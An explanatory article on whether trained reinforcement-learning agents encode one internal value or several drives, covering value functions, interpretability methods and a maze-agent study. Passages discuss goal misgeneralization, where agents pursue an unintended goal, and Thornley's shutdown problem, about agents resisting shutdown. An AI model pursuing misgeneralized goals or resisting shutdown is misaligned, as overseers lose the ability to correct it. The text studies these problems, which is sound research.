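# Do reinforcement-learning agents represent a single value? The interpretability evidence

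## Rewards, policies and value functions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which returns a number, called the reward, after each step. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. In most current work the agent is a neural network that receives an observation, such as a picture of a maze or a chess position, and chooses an action. Researchers have trained networks this way to play Go and video games, to control robots, and to improve the answers of language models.

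The training signal in reinforcement learning is a single number, but the trained network need not contain a single internal score for rating all its options. Whether trained networks do contain one is an empirical question, which only makes sense if we distinguish a few quantities.

### From reward to value

The policy is the function from what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Training aims to find a policy that earns a high return, meaning the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, writes the return from step t as

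G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to the return, and the same reward after 17 steps adds 0.84. The gap is small, but it is enough to favor the shorter route.

A value function gives an agent's expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

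Murphy illustrates both with a corridor of three squares and an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and only the lower exit gives a reward, of 1. If γ = 0.9 and the agent plays optimally, the value is 1 in the lowest square, 0.9 in the middle square and 0.81 in the top square. In the middle square, Q is 0.9 for moving down and 0.729 for moving up, since an agent that moves up can still turn round and reach the lower exit two steps later. If γ = 1, both moves have a Q of 1, so the values don't favour the shorter route. If γ = 0, both have a Q of 0, because only the immediate reward counts.

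### Training with an actor and a critic

One family of methods adjusts the policy directly. The simplest member, REINFORCE, plays through an episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and makes each action more or less probable in proportion to that sum. It works, but the sums vary a great deal from one episode to the next, and learning is slow. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, so that training compares each action with what the agent could have expected anyway. The natural baseline is V, and the difference is the advantage:

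A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the agent in the corridor is untrained and tosses a coin to choose each move. With γ = 0.9, the middle square has a value of 0.378. Moving down from it has a Q of 0.603 and moving up has a Q of 0.153, so their advantages are +0.225 and −0.225. Training therefore makes "down" more probable and "up" less probable, although both have positive expected return.

The algorithm has to learn these values. In actor-critic training, the policy is the actor, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates V or Q. In one update, the agent takes an action in state s, receives a reward r and reaches a new state s′. The algorithm computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic predicted, and uses it as a one-sample estimate of the advantage. It then moves the critic's estimate V(s) toward the better-informed estimate r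 + γV(s′). It also makes the actor more likely to repeat the action in that state if the advantage estimate is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The critic estimates how well the actor can expect to do but takes no actions, so it is not a second agent.

The actor and critic are often a single network with two outputs. A shared body processes the observation, then a policy head outputs a probability for each action and a value head outputs a single number. The combined objective Murphy gives for such networks has one term for the critic's prediction error, one for the policy, and usually a third that keeps the policy somewhat random. These terms all train the shared body, so the value head can shape the features that the policy head uses. Murphy also reports an argument that the actor and critic should be separate networks, at least in simpler architectures, because they need different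 kinds of features.

### When anything consults the critic

After training, an ordinary actor-critic agent chooses actions using only its policy head. The value head, or critic, still takes input from the shared body, but the agent doesn't use its output, so removing it would not change the agent's behavior. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) describes this as standard practice and calls it a waste of what the critic has learned. It proposes using both heads in a search at run time, in which case the critic does affect behavior.

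Other designs choose actions by comparing their values. An agent trained by Q-learning has no separate policy. It computes a Q-value for every available action and takes the action with the highest one, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. This design puts all options on one scale, though how the network arrives at each Q-value is still an open question.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi, searches a tree of possible continuations. The policy output steers the search toward promising moves, and the value output scores positions at the tips of the tree, because playing on to the end would take too much computation. Damaging the value head changes how the program plays. If the same network runs without search and picks moves from its policy head, the value head has no effect on its choices. Whether the agent uses its value estimate therefore depends on the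 program that surrounds the network.

An agent that has learned a Q-function does not necessarily use it to choose actions. Some methods for continuous actions, such as steering a robot arm, train a Q-function and then train an actor to output the action with the highest Q-value. The actor can then act without the Q-function. A policy that relied internally on a state value such as V would also need some form of look-ahead, because V does not rank actions. To choose between up and down, the agent would have to predict where each move leads and compare the values of those places.

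### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The environment computes the reward and the training algorithm uses it, but the network usually doesn't receive it as an input. Good behavior also doesn't uniquely determine the reward. If Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged. This is because the discounted added terms cancel along any path, apart from a constant fixed by the starting state (with Φ set to zero at the end). Many reward functions therefore train the same optimal behavior, and watching an agent succeed does not reveal which of them, if any, the network has internalized.

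The critic outputs a single number, a prediction of return, because a designer gave it one output and trained that output on returns. An agent trained with plain REINFORCE has a scalar reward but no critic.

The policy's own evaluation is whatever weighing of options happens between observation and action. No designer specified it, and it may not exist in any recognizable form. The question about a single value concerns this evaluation. A unified value would be one internal quantity that the agent uses to compare all its options and make its choices. The main alternative is a set of drives, internal processes that each favor one kind of outcome and can be strengthened or weakened separately.

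A policy head gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities, but this does not mean that it computes a unified value. Some value-based agents use the same formula to turn estimated rewards into choices. In Murphy's example, estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 become probabilities of 45% and 55%. A policy head's scores, however, need not estimate anything. In the corridor, the Q-value of moving down from the middle square settles at 0.9, but without a term that keeps the policy random, training keeps widening the gap between the policy's scores for "down" and "up", with no natural stopping point. The scores also rank moves, not outcomes, so two drives that each raise the score for a direction could produce them as well as a single evaluation could.

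### Tools for looking inside

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and what they do. Their tools differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from the activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the information is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this does not show that the network uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. A flexible enough probe can also compute the quantity itself, which is a particular worry for value. In the corridor, value depends only on the square, so a probe can recover it from any network that encodes the agent's position, even if the network never evaluates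 anything. A common check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and see how much worse it does.

Ablation removes part of a network's internal activity, for instance by setting a group of activations to zero or to their average, or by deleting the one direction that a probe has found. If behavior changes, the network was relying on what was removed, or the deletion disrupted something else. If behavior stays the same, the network may still have been relying on what was removed, because a redundant copy or another pathway may have taken over, as Barez and colleagues point out.

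Resampling, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, disrupts the network less. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy chosen activations from one run into the other, so each part still carries numbers it really produces. For example, the inputs might be two mazes, one with the target on the left and the other with it on the right. If copying a few activations makes the agent head for the wrong side, those activations carry the target's location in a form that the rest of the network uses. Studies often report how much of the difference in behavior the copied activations account for.

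A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations while it runs. They often compute it as the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. A shift in behavior shows that the pattern can influence the agent, but the agent may not normally rely on it. A strong intervention can also disrupt much else, so careful researchers vary the strength and check for side effects.

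Sparse autoencoders address the earlier problem of finding the right units to study. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations h as a combination h ≈ Dz, where D is a large dictionary of patterns and z switches on only a few of them at a time. Ideally each pattern corresponds to one concept, but Barez and colleagues report that some patterns duplicate others, the dictionary can change with the random seed, and 10 to 50% of the patterns in a badly tuned autoencoder never or hardly ever switch on. A pattern that switches on when reward is near is a candidate value signal, which has to be tested with an edit.

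Finally, researchers can trace the connections between units to explain how an input becomes an action. When it succeeds, this approach is the most informative, because it can show whether separate considerations are ever combined into one quantity. But it is laborious, and the explanation is seldom complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of behavior.

### Why the answer matters

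Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a trained agent will have complete and coherent preferences: of any two outcomes it prefers one or is exactly indifferent, and its choices never form a cycle. The assumption often rests on how such agents are trained. Any two numbers can be compared, so an agent that bases every choice on one number has a complete ranking. Murphy also notes that choosing a policy to maximize expected return is an instance of maximizing expected utility, the standard model of coherent choice. But that describes the aim of the training, and the trained network may not work the same way. In the corridor, the policy "always move down" earns the highest possible return without evaluating anything. The best reply is that richer environments have far too many situations for a network to store a move for each, and that a general-purpose evaluation may be the most compact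 thing to learn. That is plausible, but the network could just as plausibly learn several drives that happened to balance well in the situations training covered. The two would look alike during training but could lead to different behavior when the agent later faces a new trade-off. A single evaluation would apply its existing exchange rate to the new case, while separate drives might have no fixed exchange rate to apply.

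## How to tell one internal value from several drives

An agent that rates all its options on one internal scale can make exactly the same choices as an agent with several separate drives. Suppose an agent in a maze can go to a piece of cheese or to a corner, much like the real maze-solving agent in the next section. For a single-value agent, let the cheese be worth 10 on arrival, multiplied by 0.8 for each step away, and the corner be worth 3. When the cheese is 2 steps away, it is worth 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, so the agent goes to the cheese. At 8 steps, it is worth 10 × 0.8⁸, or about 1.7, so the agent goes to the corner. The agent switches between 5 steps, where the cheese is worth 3.3, and 6 steps, where it is worth 2.6.

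Another agent might have two drives and follow whichever is stronger. One pulls it toward the cheese and weakens with distance, and the other pulls it toward the corner with a constant strength of 3. Nothing in this agent estimates a return. If the cheese drive starts at 10 and loses 1.25 with every step of distance, its strength is 3.75 at 5 steps and 2.5 at 6. This agent therefore switches at the same distance as the first agent, and someone who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart.

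### A single-number description always exists

Watching the agent for longer would not help much, because some reward function fits almost any behavior. The proof uses entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) − τ log π(a|s)

where π is its policy and τ, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth. Averaged over actions, the second term is τ times the entropy of the policy, a standard measure of randomness.

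Let π₀ be any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose the reward r(s, a) = τ log π₀(a|s). An agent that follows π₀ then collects τ log π₀ − τ log π₀ = 0 at every step, so its value, with the bonus included, is zero in every state. An agent that follows some other policy π collects on average, in state s,

Σₐ π(a|s) [τ log π₀(a|s) − τ log π(a|s)] = −τ KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive when they differ. Any departure from π₀ therefore lowers the reward, so π₀ is the best policy for this reward.

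For example, take an agent that moves up 90% of the time and down 10% of the time, with τ = 1. The reward for up is log 0.9 = −0.105 and the reward for down is log 0.1 = −2.303. The agent's average reward is −0.325 and its entropy bonus is +0.325, so its total score is zero. If it always moved up, it would lose the bonus and score −0.105, and if it chose each move half the time, it would score −0.511.

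An ordinary policy head gives every action a nonzero probability, so the construction also applies to the two-drive agent, as long as its choices are slightly noisy. The resulting scalar only relabels the agent's own probabilities, so its existence is not evidence about what the network computes.

Adding the canceling terms from the previous section gives many other rewards that fit equally well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any function v(s) at all, the reward

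r(s, a) = τ log π₀(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

makes π₀ optimal and makes v its value function. The derivation above is the case v = 0. In the three-square corridor of the previous section, a reward consists of six numbers, one for each square and move. The policy fixes three of them, because the two probabilities in each square must sum to one, and the other three are free. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, add a least-squares rule that picks one reward from the family, but they present it as a way of choosing a representative, and it does not reveal which reward was the true one.

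Observing an agent in two environments reveals more than observing it in one. Cao and colleagues show that if the walls or the discount factor change but the reward must stay the same, the two policies will typically either determine the reward up to an added constant or rule out any common reward. A two-drive agent could fail that test, but so could a single-value agent that plans badly, since the theorem assumes optimal play in both environments. Passing would show only that the agent behaves as if it had one reward.

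### When drives add up to one value

The line between a value and a set of drives is also somewhat blurry, because a single value can combine several signals. Suppose a network computes a food signal and a safety signal for each option, adds twice the first to the second, and chooses the option with the highest total. This network has a unified value made from two signals, since it scores every option with a single number.

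Fixed weights are essential to this distinction. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) builds on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the drives and their combination all rank gambles in line with the standard axioms of expected utility, and the combination is indifferent between two gambles whenever every drive is, then the combination must be a weighted sum of the drives' values, with the same weights in every state.

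Even fixed weights can fail over time if the drives discount the future differently. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses at each step between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00, but playing once and then working forever is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three. The agent maximizes a single number at each step, but how much play counts relative to work on a given date changes as that date approaches. Pitis proves that no combined reward that depends only on the current state and action can avoid this in general, though an agent that keeps track of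 its past choices can.

The policy head's scores are not enough to show a single value either, since separate drives can also produce them. A single value would have to appear earlier in the network, as a rating of the outcomes themselves, and the agent's choices would have to depend on it. The studies of trained agents include four tests relevant to this question.

### Common scale and mediation

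The first test is whether the agent values different goods on a common scale. Researchers train a probe to read the value of cheese from the network's activations, then apply it unchanged to a different good. If both goods share a scale, the agent should choose about evenly between them whenever the probe's readings are equal. The goods must differ in more than distance, because otherwise the probe may only be reading distance. For example, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step, cheese worth 10 that is 5 steps away and a nut worth 5 that is 2 steps away have nearly the same value (3.3 and 3.2), but a probe that read only distance would rate them very differently.

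A common scale could still be a by-product that the policy ignores, like a critic's output after training. The second test, mediation, checks whether editing the reading changes the agent's choices. Raising the reading for cheese should make the agent choose cheese more often, but this would also happen if the agent had a separate cheese drive. If the value is unified, applying the same change to the activations for the corner or the nut should make the agent favor those by a similar amount. If each good needs its own edit, the network probably has separate drives.

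This test needs limits on how researchers may read the signal. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied experiments that match parts of a network to the variables of a proposed algorithm. The experimenter resamples activations and counts how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They proved that if the translation between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also reached 100% accuracy on this measure using language models with random weights, on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right person's name. Those models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the translation.

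A researcher with a flexible enough translation could find a "unified value" in the two-drive maze agent, and could even steer the agent with it. This is the internal counterpart of the reward τ log π. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that such a translation would guarantee perfect control of the network, so control alone is weak evidence of a single value. The usual safeguard is to allow only simple readings, such as one direction in the activations or one channel (a grid of activations that roughly maps the scene for one feature). It also helps to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. Sutter and colleagues found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on, so simplicity seems to reflect something the network has learned. But a simple reading would miss a value spread across activations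 in a complicated way, so a negative result doesn't rule one out.

### Consistency

An agent that ranks its options on a single scale cannot make choices that form a cycle. If it prefers cheese to an apple and the apple to a nut, it must also prefer cheese to the nut. An agent with several drives can violate this rule if the drives' weights depend on context.

Suppose cheese is worth 10 and is 6 steps away, an apple is worth 8 at 4 steps, and a nut is worth 6 at 2 steps. The agent scores each option as its worth minus its distance times a weight. The weight is normally 0.5, but it rises to 1.5 when one option is at least 4 steps nearer than the other.

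| On offer | Weight on distance | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or apple | 0.5 | 7 and 6 | Cheese |
| Apple or nut | 0.5 | 6 and 5 | Apple |
| Cheese or nut | 1.5 | 1 and 3 | Nut |

The agent chooses cheese over the apple, the apple over the nut, and the nut over cheese. No fixed weight could produce this cycle. With any weight below 1, the agent would prefer cheese, then the apple, then the nut. With any weight above 1, the order would reverse, and at exactly 1 all three would tie. Each choice in the table still comes from comparing two numbers, so an experiment with only one pair of goods would miss the cycle.

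A scalar description of an agent's behavior always exists, even when its preferences form a cycle, because the reward τ log π can rate "go to the nut" differently depending on what else is on offer. A cycle does count against the stronger claim that each good has a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Behavior can therefore refute that kind of unified value, though it cannot establish one.

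The refutation depends on the context being irrelevant. Food may be worth more to an agent that is running out of energy, and a single value function would reflect that. The color of the walls, or an object behind glass, should make no difference. Apparent inconsistency can also come from mistaken beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent in a grid may miss its goal while acting sensibly on a wrong picture of the grid. An agent with a single value could produce the cycle above if it misjudged the distance to the nut only when cheese was also in view. Researchers can look inside the network to check what distance it has encoded before they attribute the cycle to its preferences.

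### Ties and preferential gaps

An agent that picks two options equally often may rate them the same, or it may have no rating that covers both. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley separates the two cases by asking what happens after a small improvement, or "sweetening", to one option. Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would sometimes choose each. An agent that lacks a preference is indifferent if any improvement to one option, however slight, makes it prefer that option, and any worsening makes it prefer the other. It has a preferential gap if it still lacks a preference after some improvement or worsening.

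Thornley illustrates indifference with a choice between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. If one envelope held an extra bill, anyone would take that envelope. Thornley's example of a gap in preferences, which complete preferences don't have, is a choice between careers as an accountant and a clown, at salaries where neither seems preferable. Paying the clown an extra dollar a year probably wouldn't settle the choice.

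Trained agents need a slightly different test, because most choose at random to some extent. Suppose an agent has a single scale and a temperature of 0.5, and two options are tied on that scale. Raising the value of one by 0.1 raises the probability that the agent chooses it from 50% to 55%. If "reliably" means 95% of the time, the agent counts as having a preference only when the advantage reaches about 1.5. By Thornley's definitions, it has a preferential gap for every smaller improvement, even though it uses a single scale. A better test is whether the probability changes at all when one option improves. Researchers with access to the policy head can read the probabilities directly instead of running hundreds of trials to detect a five-point shift.

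The internal version of the test is to find an apparent tie, slightly raise the signal for one option by editing activations, and see whether the tie breaks. If the agent uses a single scale, the probability of choosing that option should rise smoothly with the size of the edit. If the probability stays flat, the two options may not share a scale, or the edit may not influence the mechanism that makes the choice. A control can distinguish these explanations by checking whether the same edit changes another choice, such as one between that option and a slightly better one of the same kind.

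A scalar reward can even train an agent toward gap-like behavior. Thornley proposed giving agents less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories (courses of events from start to shutdown) of the same length, so that they learn to choose lengths at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues applied the idea to agents that collect coins in small grids and can press a button to prolong the game. The agents earn more reward for making each length equally likely and collecting as many coins as possible within each.

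Thornley's argument about completeness gives a test for such an agent. If the agent prefers two coins to one in a long game, then on a single scale a short game can tie with at most one of those long games. Say the scale counts coins one for one, the temperature is 0.5, and the short game ties with the one-coin long game. Adding a second coin should then raise the probability of choosing the long game from 50% to 88%. If the probability stays at 50%, the agent is not using the scale that ranks coins to choose between lengths.

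### What a policy has to carry

All four tests are meant to detect a value signal, but a competent policy may not need one. In a simple example from *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), an agent on a number line moves one step left or right and loses 1 for each step it spends away from its goal. The value of its position depends only on its distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is −2.71 whether the goal is three steps to the left or three steps to the right, so the value alone is not enough to choose a direction.

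They call a compressed description of the goal value-sufficient if, given the description and the current state, the full goal adds no information about the value. They call it action-sufficient if the full goal adds no information about the best action. They prove that a description can be value-sufficient without being action-sufficient. They then tested many descriptions in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent moves two cubes, which is small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Success depended much more on information about the best action than on information about the value. A description that kept only the directions to the goal tended to work well, even without the distances. The exact optimal value did badly when used alone as the description.

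The same thing happened in simulated robot tasks where a high-level policy passes compressed subgoals to a low-level one. Replacing descriptions learned from value prediction with ones learned from action prediction raised the success rate from 16% to 41% with three cubes and from 1% to 28% with four.

A policy can choose well without encoding value, and a network that encodes state value needs something else to act on it. The network could still have a unified value, since it could use Q-values or look ahead. But researchers who find state value in a network also have to identify the step that turns it into a choice of action.

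Q-values carry far more information, at least for agents trained on many goals. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask when an agent's Q-values determine a unique model of its environment in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. The Q-values may not determine a unique model in a maze with a reward only at the goal, because two squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value. But in a finite environment without randomness, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. With random transitions, their general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

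Their method searches for the model of the environment that best fits the agent's Q-values, policies and known rewards. They tested it on a simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach four positions. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model could reach target speeds almost optimally, even though the original agent had trained only on positions.

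It is risky to infer an agent's values from a rich internal picture of the world. In a second experiment, one agent learned to drive a car to four positions and another learned to reach four velocities. The models recovered from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, although the agents had different goals. The result shows that an outside algorithm can extract such a model from Q-values, but not that the agents consult one when they act, and it does not cover agents that learn no Q-values. An agent with Q-values for four goals also has four separate scales, and the Q-values do not specify how much of one goal is worth giving up for another.

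### Whether goals can be found inside a network at all

A more radical objection is that there is no definite goal to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behavior or from a network's internals. They make two arguments against internal probes. First, different systems, or one system at different times, can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so there may be no common signature to detect. Second, a goal may lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse that finds cheese may only be looking for something yellow, so describing its goal as cheese depends partly on cheese being the yellow thing in the maze.

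They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a fair test, the second classifier did no better than chance.

The experiment is weak evidence about agents because its networks sorted points into classes and did not pursue goals over time. The classifier also had to find a pattern in the weights that held across separately trained networks, whereas most interpretability studies compare activations within one network as its inputs change. In networks with hidden layers, reordering the hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, which makes patterns in raw weights especially hard to find. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier could explain the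 failure, though both linear and non-linear classifiers failed.

The argument from different mechanisms is stronger, but it counts against a universal goal detector, not against the mediation and sweetening tests. Those tests measure what a signal does in one particular network, so two networks with quite different circuitry can both pass. The point about yellow cheese affects what we call the goal more than the structure of the choice. If an agent compares "yellow thing" and "corner" on one scale, that remains true whatever the yellow thing turns out to be.

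Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or just an end to hunger, and no list of goods is uniquely correct. A network might weigh cheese against the corner on one scale and still avoid traps through a separate reflex. Researchers would then find a single value if they tested only cheese and corners, but not if they also tested traps. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and the main assumption in these tests is which options to compare.

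## Choices and activation edits in a maze-solving agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes, a real counterpart to the agent that weighs cheese against a corner. They analyzed the network's choices and then edited its activations. To their knowledge, they were the first to locate a goal representation in a trained policy network, meaning activations that track a target and affect whether the agent heads for it.

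Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, originally trained the network to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their examples, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

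Their formal definition takes many possible reward functions and averages the probability that an agent pursuing each one would behave as observed in a run. It compares this with the same average for many policies that pursue nothing and only react to what is in front of them. If the first average is higher but the agent earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid, the probability that a simulated run came from a goal-directed agent was 99.99% for runs to the place where the goal used to be and 7% for runs that wandered until they hit a memorized path. The definition does not require a single goal, so an agent that went to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next could count as goal-directed both times, under a different reward each time.

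In the maze task, the mouse starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, each on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. For network n, they placed the cheese at random within the n × n squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it takes a 64 × 64 pixel picture as input. It has no memory, so its action probabilities depend only on the current picture.

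In testing, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top-right corner. In a few mazes it reached neither.

### When the agent goes to the cheese

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the agent's route doesn't show which one it prefers. Mini and colleagues therefore ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept only those with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

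They tested 11 features of the maze as predictors, and six beat this baseline on their own. Many of the features were closely correlated, which makes regression coefficients unreliable. They therefore fitted all six together on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three whose coefficients never changed sign:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
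- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Together they correctly predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time, with a little over a third fewer errors than the baseline.

| Distances used in the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess cheese) | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
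| Without steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

The agent's choice between cheese and corner therefore depends on the layout. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues.

The effect of straight-line distance is hard to reconcile with maximizing return. Reaching the corner earns no reward, and with the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, cheese is worth 9.95 from 5 steps away and still 9.51 from 50. An agent that maximized the training return would take the cheese in both cases.

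Suppose instead that training had given the agent a fixed value for the corner as well, and a steeper discount. Each option's value would still depend only on the number of steps to reach it. This agent should therefore treat two mazes with the same step counts alike, even if the cheese in one is just behind a wall and so closer in a straight line. The regression suggests the real agent is more likely to go for the cheese behind the wall. Mini and colleagues describe cheese-seeking as activated by seeing cheese nearby.

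This result is less secure than the overall accuracy. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are correlated at 0.886, so either can largely replace the other. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also repeated the regression on the networks with n = 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine of the 13 networks, zero in three and positive in one. This coefficient was largest in the network they had chosen to study.

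The distance from the cheese to the corner is stronger evidence. Its coefficient was negative in all 13 networks, and dropping the variable lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. This effect is also hard to explain if the agent discounts by steps, because a greater straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner doesn't make the cheese take longer to reach.

Step count also affects the agent's choice, though a simple regression could exaggerate the effect. The agent samples its moves from probabilities, so a longer route gives it more chances to stray even if it set out for the cheese. To rule this out, the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese while keeping straight-line distances from the decision square fixed. The agent became far less likely to turn toward the cheese at that square.

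None of this rules out a single internal score. The agent might rate both options on one scale but estimate distance badly. Tracing a route through a maze is difficult for a convolutional network, and straight-line distance is easier to compute and usually close. Members of the team proposed a single utility function that might produce much of the pattern. It gives the agent a reward at every step for being near the corner, plus a fixed amount for the cheese, and is calculated as if the episode continued after the agent reached the cheese. They doubted that it would predict the choices well, but had not tested it. The choice statistics are therefore much stronger evidence against an agent that maximizes discounted reward with accurate distances than against an agent with one inaccurate score.

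### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for the goal inside the network by examining a layer about halfway through. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for 32,768 in total. They moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose activations followed it. In channel 55, for example, activations are positive at the cheese's position.

They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the agent's behavior should change only when the other maze has its cheese in a different place. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

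The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. A finer measurement, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, makes this clearer. Resampling with cheese at a random position changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, and resampling with cheese in the same position still changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the cheese-tracking channels were noticeably sensitive to where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels encoded position alone, but the average includes many squares where the cheese's position hardly affects the best move, which dilutes the effect.

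In one experiment, researchers changed a single activation in channel 55, setting it to +5.5 at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square in the maze. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. But just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, it sometimes ignored the chosen square, especially when the square was far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, they calculated how likely the agent was to walk straight to each target. For a route of t steps, the score is

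P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so long and short routes are comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all 11 channels, with a weaker edit of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695.

These scores are per-step averages, which can make control look stronger than it is. If every move on a 10-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk the whole route without a detour only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time, so small differences in the score matter. These percentages understate how often the agent reaches the target, because it can take a detour and still arrive.

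Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find. The edits raised the score at every distance from the route to the corner, but the agent still tended to head for the corner. That tendency seems to compete with the edited target.

### The cheese vector and the corner vector

A second set of edits changed the whole layer at once. To compute a "cheese vector", Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without. The vector is the difference between the two sets of activations:

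c = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

They then replaced the activations h with h + αc at every later step. With α = −1, this subtracts the vector. At the starting square, subtracting it restores the activations of the maze without cheese, so it is guaranteed to have an effect there. Elsewhere the activations are different, so the same vector may not work.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the agent turned toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector did not increase that probability.

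To make the corner vector, the researchers altered a maze so that its top-right reachable square was higher up, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. They had noticed that an open path to the extreme top right attracted the agent more strongly. Adding this vector in other parts of the maze made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there.

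Turner, who supervised the project and derived the corner vector, tried the vector at different strengths in individual mazes. In one maze, it had a minor effect at half strength and a large one at full strength. At 20 times full strength, the agent's action probabilities stopped making sense. The vector usually had little effect in small mazes.

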